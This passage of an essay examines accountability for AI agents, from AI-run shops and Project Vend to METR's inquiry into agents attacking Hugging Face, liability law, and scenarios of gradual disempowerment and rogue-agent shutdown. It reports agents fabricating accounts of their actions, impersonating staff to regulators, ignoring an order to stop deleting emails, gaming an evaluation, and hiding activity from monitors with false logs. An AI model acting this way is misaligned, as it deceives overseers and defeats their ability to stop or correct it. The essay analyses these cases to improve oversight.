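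These losses are weak evidence about how well AI can manage a business. Developers have since released stronger models, and nobody tested a human manager with the same budget and premises. A person might also have struggled to make a profit selling candles at that rent.

### Who noticed the mistakes

People caught most of the errors. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggesting that staff cook them in a high-speed oven. The baristas warned that the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Yet Andon Labs' profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*) calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". The company may be right about a business that makes thousands of decisions an hour,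 but its own cafés and shops still depend on employees to notice mistakes.

In August, the press reported that Luna had dismissed a worker. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the agent "decided to fire" the employee, and described the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing. The conversation logs differ from this account, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had stopped applying it. Andon Labs told the agent to search its stored notes for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The headline would mislead a court hearing a challenge to the dismissal, because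 the court would need to know that people had prompted the recommendation.

An agent's own account can be misleading too. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, responds to a request for logs that separate human decisions from the AI's. It claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. But a shop assistant told *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks that Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Both could be true if each small order counts as a decision, so the claim reveals little about who controls the business.

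Claudius made much clearer false claims in the first phase of Project Vend. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and the next morning promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. Its notes later described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security team explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

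An investigator with only those notes would have found a neat but false explanation. The record therefore has to come from the software around the agent, which can automatically log every message and tool use. Such a log would have contained no record of a meeting, though Anthropic still doesn't know exactly what triggered the episode.

### An agent to supervise the agent

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Seymour.

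Both agents ran on the same model, which made Seymour a poor check on Claudius. If a shopkeeper misses one bad deal in ten and a supervisor independently misses one in ten of those, one bad deal in a hundred gets through. If the supervisor misses the same deals as the shopkeeper, one in ten gets through. Claudius and Seymour were both ready to lock in the January price of 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

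Anthropic had more success with requiring research before each quote and with using a separate agent only for custom merchandise. A company that relies on one AI to check another should at least measure how many of the other's errors the checker catches.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Investigators face a much larger task when many agents act together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August.

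METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At one minute per item, one person would need almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read everything. METR published its report 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. Investigations on this scale need a large team, or else sampling or sorting software, either of which can miss an important exchange.

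METR was more tentative about motive, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Their messages are evidence for that, but Claudius's imaginary meeting shows why an agent's written reasons aren't proof. It is also hard to tell from the messages alone why about 700 agents joined and about 500 didn't. To find out, investigators would have to rerun the agents with particular messages removed, and even a rerun with nothing removed might turn out differently.

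OpenAI operated the agents, so METR depended on it for access to their records. A victim of a less cooperative company would need a court or regulator to demand the records, as the subpostmasters did to get Fujitsu's error log. This case was also relatively simple because one company ran all 1,200 agents. If 50 companies had run them, investigators would have had to combine 50 sets of logs, much as the SEC had to combine brokers' and exchanges' records after the 2010 crash.

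### Who answers in law

The victim of an agent's mistake can't sue the agent, because the law generally treats software as a tool that owns nothing. Which person or company is liable depends on the kind of claim.

The rules are clearest for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, so Andon Labs would normally have to pay for the toilet seat covers. In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid this sort of responsibility by arguing that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

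Courts have more trouble when a case depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer had known, since the program could only follow his instructions. That approach helps little with a language model whose developers never considered the kind of transaction in dispute.

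Injuries raise the question of fault. Newser's *At This Cafe, the Staff Is Human but the Boss Is AI* (2026) includes a Swedish professor's question about who would be to blame if a customer of Andon Labs' café got food poisoning. Suppose the agent had bought unsafe ingredients:

| Possible defendant | Reason to hold it liable | Difficulty for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The café company | It sold the food and chose to let an agent buy the ingredients | If the law requires fault, showing how it should have supervised the agent |
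| The barista | He served food that he should have known was unsafe | He may have had no way to tell, and has little money |
| The supplier of the agent | It connected the model to unreliable tools or gave it poor instructions | Getting hold of the logs and the instructions |
| The developer of the model | It released a defective product | Showing that the model caused the error, not the tools around it |

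The café company should usually be liable first, because it chose to use the agent, profits from it and can buy insurance. It could then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Otherwise a sick customer would have to establish which of several companies caused the mistake. This problem will matter more if other businesses adopt Pion, a platform Andon Labs announced in September for handing a whole company over to agents. The business, the supplier of its agents and the developer of the model could then be three different companies, each with a reason to blame the others.

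Lawmakers have removed some of the obstacles to holding companies liable for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software developers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it doesn't, whereas British courts presumed in the subpostmasters' cases that Horizon worked. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it won't help someone whom an agent overcharged or unfairly refused a job.

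A company without human managers would be harder to hold responsible. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law might already allow one. A founder would create a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. Critics reply that many states dissolve companies left without members, often after 90 days. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warned that criminals would find such companies useful and that states competing for incorporation business might not stop them.

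A court could take money from a company run by AI agents or close it, but the threat of a fine would not worry anyone inside it. Its founders could also leave it with too little money to pay its victims. Legislators could require every company that uses agents to carry insurance and to name a person with the power to stop the agents, since a person without that power would only take the blame for harm they could not prevent.

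### Identifiers and registries

A victim can't sue anyone without knowing whose agent caused the harm. To address this, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, includes such identifiers in a wider set of tools, along with ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, report incidents and reverse an agent's actions.

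Suppose a shop's agent orders $400 worth of candles and sends the wholesaler an identifier with a digital signature. The wholesaler's software confirms with the identifier's issuer that the signature is genuine, that a particular company is responsible for the agent, and that the agent may spend up to $500. The software then saves the identifier with the order. If the agent later orders the same candles 50 times, the wholesaler knows which company to contact, and an investigator can match the wholesaler's records with the shop's.

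A central registry would list agents or their operators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for registering agents, just as companies must register before they can do business. Registering each running copy would be impractical when one operator can start 1,200 at once. Registering the operator and having it issue identifiers to its agents would be more sensible, provided it must record which agent had which identifier.

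The main objection is that people who intend harm won't identify their agents. Many capable models are free to download, so nobody needs a supplier's permission to run one. Platforms, banks and public offices could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but an agent could still pose as a person. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the AI agent Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. To catch this reliably, the city would have to make everyone prove who they are, and people would lose their anonymity.

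Identifiers also create a record of what people do through their agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues warned that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that collect the data. Coded identifiers like those in the American share-trading database could partly address these concerns. They could let a wholesaler verify that someone is responsible for an agent, while allowing only a court or regulator to learn who.

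### Agents that refuse to break the law

For some harms, identifying an agent's owner afterward is too late. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents should be designed to refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever controls them. A human subordinate may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but nobody can imprison software. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them rights. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power. If a minister ordered a blackout of an opposition district, a law-following agent could refuse, as a human engineer might have.

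Project Vend shows that willingness to obey the law isn't enough. Neither agent noticed the legal problem with the onion contract, though Seymour cancelled it once an employee explained the law. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage, until another employee objected. An agent can be given rules about wages, but many laws depend on what is "reasonable", and lawyers disagree about how a court would apply them. An agent that refused whenever it had a doubt would be useless, but if it always adopted its owner's interpretation, it wouldn't restrain the owner.

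Crimes also often depend on intent, and it is unclear whether software can have any. O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that courts already infer the intentions of companies, and that a legislature can define an agent's duties by what it does and what information it has. Such a definition would work for a ban on impersonating officials, but much less well for fraud, because the same false statement may be a lie or a mistake.

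Obedience to law is also dangerous where the law is unjust. Officials have sometimes softened cruel laws by enforcing them slowly or not at all, and a system that always followed the law would remove that protection. This is a strong reason to limit agents' duty to refusing serious and clearly defined crimes, and not to make them report or police the people they work for. Operators should also remain liable for what their agents do. If a certificate that an agent follows the law were a complete defence, a company would have little reason to check whether the agent still did so after its next update.

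## The scenario of a fully automated economy

The AI-run shops in San Francisco and Stockholm buy from ordinary suppliers and sell to people, and few would suffer if they closed. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagined a very different economy in his 2021 online essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His "production web" is a network of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. In this scenario, nobody can tell what the companies are aiming at, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

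### The production web

In the scenario, software firms first sell assistants that analyse a company's cash, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies in nearly every industry then use it to replace managers, and sometimes chief executives, and companies that hold back lose business to competitors that use it.

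In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, as well as factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply everything they need, including improvements to their own software. Within a few years, most have replaced their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the payment records they would have used for an audit.

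At first, customers have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Low prices also protect the companies in court, because judges in competition cases mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. Each company aims roughly to produce as much as possible, but its actual aims are encoded in the parameters of trained models. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies supply people's basic needs from well-defended sites. In Critch's ending, the companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

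Critch changes the details to show how little they matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how the spending benefits society. Some countries then attract the companies with looser rules and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. People ask their governments to shut the companies down, but that would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who needs them to survive. This version is more troubling for accountability because governments could have much better records than in the original story and still be unable to act on them.

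Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, competition pushes the economy towards automation whichever company moves first, so shutting down or correcting one company would change little.

### How much an hour is worth

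An example with invented figures can illustrate the pressure. Two companies each start the year with $1 million, handle one contract at a time, earn 0.1 percent of their money on each contract and reinvest the profit. Both work 240 eight-hour days. They differ only in how long human approval takes, which is a day per contract at one company and an hour at the other.

| | A day per contract | An hour per contract |
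|---|---|---|
| Contracts in the year | 240 | 1,920 |
| Money at the end, without serious mistakes | $1.27 million | $6.81 million |
| Money at the end, if one hurried contract in 480 loses half the company's money | $1.27 million | About $430,000 |

Without serious mistakes, the slower company would have to earn about 0.8 percent on each contract to keep up, eight times as much as the faster one. Few directors would defend spending a day on approval if it required that. The last row shows what happens if a full day is long enough to catch the disastrous contracts. The faster company suffers four of them and ends the year with less than half of what it started with. Knight Capital similarly ruined itself in 45 minutes of unchecked trading.

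Competition therefore rewards careful approval when a company pays for its own mistakes. If the damage falls on a river or on another company's customers, the faster company keeps its $6.81 million. The example also assumes an endless supply of contracts, but real companies don't have one. One admiring reader of Critch's essay objected that the essay assumes efficiency, although big companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can turn against them. An electricity network with no rival faces less competitive pressure than a wholesaler, so its regulator could let it take a day over important decisions without driving it out of business.

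### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument than Critch's stories about companies, covering the economy, culture and the state. According to the paper, these systems serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't work without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

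In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. People buy what they want with money they usually earn by working. If AI does their work more cheaply, they lose their wages and companies lose a reason to make what they want. They also become less able to apply pressure deliberately through strikes and boycotts, because software can replace strikers and people without wages have almost no spending to withhold.

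Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff armies and offices, and obey the law. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers has encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used automated police would have less reason to do either. Elections might continue, but politicians would risk less by ignoring voters, and citizens could not count on human officials to refuse abusive orders.

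Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which depend largely on rents such as oil revenue and are less answerable to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Average incomes in Saudi Arabia and Oman are well above the world average. Those two countries are better evidence of a different danger, that a government can share out wealth and still give people little say. Norway was a working democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that rents are less harmful where citizens already hold power. This supports the paper's more useful argument that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

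A tax could replace people's lost wages without restoring the influence they had as workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to wages. Automation then triples output to 300 and ends wage labour. A 30 percent tax would raise 90 units, so the former workers could receive 50 percent more than they used to earn. But they could no longer withhold their work, and would depend on the government to keep paying them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because an economic problem becomes the political problem of keeping the state responsive to people's interests. They call it relative disempowerment when people remain comfortable but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, companies run by AI outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford necessities.

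### Owners, citizens and leaders

Researchers who commented on Critch's essay asked why the shareholders do so badly in it. Competition may force companies to automate and reinvest, but it doesn't determine who owns the proceeds. The owners of an automated steelworks could still tell its AI manager to pay dividends, or to invest in farms if food ran short. A manager that let the owners starve would not be doing what they wanted. The disaster would then be due more to misalignment, the failure to make AI pursue the goals its users intend, than to competition.

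Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined directors who meet their AI chief executive regularly at first and then tell it to act without them, because their rivals are faster. The AI warns them that it will follow their wishes less closely, and they accept this. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but no board can arrange that alone. If, to use an invented figure, each quarter of unsupervised decisions preserved 99 percent of the match between what the directors want and what the company does, 67 percent would be left after ten years.

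The critics answered that alignment research is meant to prevent a system from drifting this far from its owners' wishes. They are right that competition alone doesn't explain how owners could lose everything. But preventing this drift protects only the owners, because a company that obeys them perfectly can still cut off, overcharge or poison people who have no shares in it.

A second group of critics expects those people to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens a danger but omit feedback that would slow it. People interpret events, form movements and resist, often before a technology has had its full effect. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a social upheaval, or "social singularity". This makes a gradual, uncontested loss of power less likely, but the alternative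 he describes includes serious conflict and isn't necessarily safer.

Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice and stop the process, and answered "not necessarily". Companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The tobacco example also supports Jedlička's view, since many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco despite the industry's money. But that took a long time, and people did not rely on tobacco for necessities such as heating, as they would on automated infrastructure.

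People may also form their view of the economy with the help of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deferring to AI as harmful only when it distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. The study connects this to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which teams of people and AI that express distorted values could still win business from people working alone if the teams are more efficient. A public that relied on such systems for its news might react late to changes in the economy, or react to the wrong thing.

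Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that the people at the top would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that wages may disappear but points out that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it. Perhaps dozens of people control the few leading countries and AI companies. Aligned AI would tell those people truthfully where competition was leading, and they would have strong reason to make a deal. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

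Ownership is less secure than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite its strong starting position. Davidson also made the best case he could for the opposing view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the dangers, and to think it fair for AI to spend resources on its own projects. Those who insist on the truth use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

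Nobody can yet test such probabilities, and other estimates are far more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction. Davidson's objection still concedes a great deal about legitimate authority, because if a few dozen people keep control and everyone else loses it, a resident whose electricity goes off still has no way to hold anyone to account.

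Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. The results may be better, but competence alone doesn't give anyone the right to decide, as Stone and Mittelstadt argued. Davidson also suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when the problem is easier to understand and better AI can help. Waiting is sensible only if people will still be able to change course by then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on machines isn't enough to meet this definition. A country that automated its water supply but could still run it by hand would have given up very little.

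### Stopping a system that people need

In March, Fortune reported that an AI agent had bulk-deleted emails belonging to its user, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI agents behave as intended. The agent kept deleting them after she told it to stop, so she stopped it herself. She could do this because she controlled the agent and nobody else relied on it.

Governments would find it much harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, examines whether officials in the United States could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

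Their example is an agent that a medium-sized company has adapted for commercial cyber operations and runs on rented equipment in a shared data centre. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new accounts for itself. It also sends its operator false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the underlying model has licensed it out and can't switch the agent off. Colgan and colleagues list six responses, from the most precise to the bluntest:

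| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or operator | It hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' equipment |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
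| Force network companies to cut it off | Internet and network companies | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut the electricity supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the most realistic route. A judge could order an unwilling data centre operator to shut down, but getting an order takes time. Cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building, and many small sites could be hosting the model, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. None of these measures would help against an agent that could copy itself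 elsewhere before officials could issue an order.

These findings bear on the popular demand for an AI "kill switch." The website of U.S. Rep. Lieu's office carries one such call, made after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A law that only gave an official the power to stop AI would leave most of the obstacles in their table in place.

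An escaped agent is still the easier case in one respect, because hardly anyone wants it to keep running. Suppose instead that an automated company delivers a city's food, and that officials see a 20 percent chance that it will cause $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $40 million. Stopping the company costs the city $5 million a day until somebody else can make the deliveries. These figures are also invented:

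| Time needed to replace the company | Cost of stopping it | Would officials stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $10 million | Yes, because the expected damage is greater |
| 20 days | $100 million | Only if they were more than 50 percent sure of the damage |
| 60 days | $300 million | No, even if they were certain |

The more a society depends on a system, the more certain officials need to be before they act, and opacity makes that certainty harder to reach. In the middle row, they would have to be more than 50 percent sure about a system they can't see into. They would probably wait for better evidence, which might come only when the system causes damage.

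If the people who run the company also realize that stopping it would do more harm than any government would accept, fines and inspections lose much of their force long before there is an emergency. The FAA already faces a mild version of this problem, since it can ground every plane in the country but can't quickly do without the contractor that runs its network.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". For the impossible cases, it recommends investing in resilience beforehand to limit what an AI system could attack. The food company shows that regaining control can become extremely costly even if the software never escapes or deceives anyone, as long as it works well enough that the city lets the alternatives to it disappear.

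### Safeguards

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries have more reason to evade a limit the more they lose by complying. Stopgaps can still be valuable if they keep other options open.

One suggestion is to require human oversight of critical decisions. The company in the earlier example that approves 1,920 contracts a year could have a person read each one, but a company that signs a million a day could only have people approve them unread. It makes more sense to reserve for people a few decisions that can be made slowly: what an essential system should aim for, who goes without in a shortage, and when to switch the system off. People can debate these for weeks without delaying deliveries. They would also need some advice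 from sources other than the system they were deciding about.

A speed limit would deal with competition more directly. If the law made both companies in the earlier example wait a day before each contract, neither would lose business by using that day to check. But each would end the year with $1.27 million, while two companies that worked by the hour and avoided disaster might have had $6.81 million each. Limiting only the largest contracts, or those for land, water and energy, would cost the companies less. Automatic pauses can work in share markets, but there an exchange can make all its traders stop at once. A company abroad could ignore a national waiting period, which is how the stricter countries lose out in Critch's story. Competing companies might also break competition law if they agreed on a delay among themselves, so governments would have to set it.

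Limits on concentration make it less disruptive to stop any one supplier. If ten companies each deliver a tenth of a city's food, the other nine can replace one by each delivering 11 percent more, whereas if two companies each deliver half, the other has to double its output. But ten companies that use the same AI model could all need stopping on the same day, so the limit has to cover models as well as companies. More suppliers also means more competition, which drives the production web. Combining many suppliers with a shared speed limit is therefore more promising than either alone.

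Public ownership would give citizens a claim on the profits and the government an undisputed right to direct the system. It would not ensure that anyone understood the system, that the government used that right well, or that workers had a say. Most workers in Chile's state-owned factories had no say in Cybersyn. Ownership could also let the government live on income from the machines and depend less on taxpayers. Citizens would be better protected if they held part of the shares individually and any change to their dividends needed approval from a court rather than a minister.

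*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends private ownership, proposing that AI agents be held in corporations that humans own. It considers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment, and replies that the returns from automation will flow somewhere regardless, that governments can redistribute them, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. Human owners would at least give victims someone to sue. But the reply depends on governments staying responsive, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

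Maintained manual capacity, meaning the people and equipment to run a service without its AI, strengthens the power to stop that AI more than any other measure. In the food example, having enough depots, drivers and planners to restore deliveries in two days would cut the cost of stopping from $300 million to $10 million. A company under competitive pressure won't pay for idle depots, so a regulator would have to require them of every supplier or pay for them from taxes. Nobody could afford a manual copy of a whole automated economy, so a government could start with water, electricity, basic food, medicines and payments, and aim for a reduced service that keeps people safe.

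Such a reserve can fail when it is needed, because people lose skills they don't practise and suppliers stop making the parts. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A regulator could also measure how many days each essential service can run with its AI switched off. To test this, it would have to switch the AI off in one district at a quiet time of year, with staff standing by to turn it back on.
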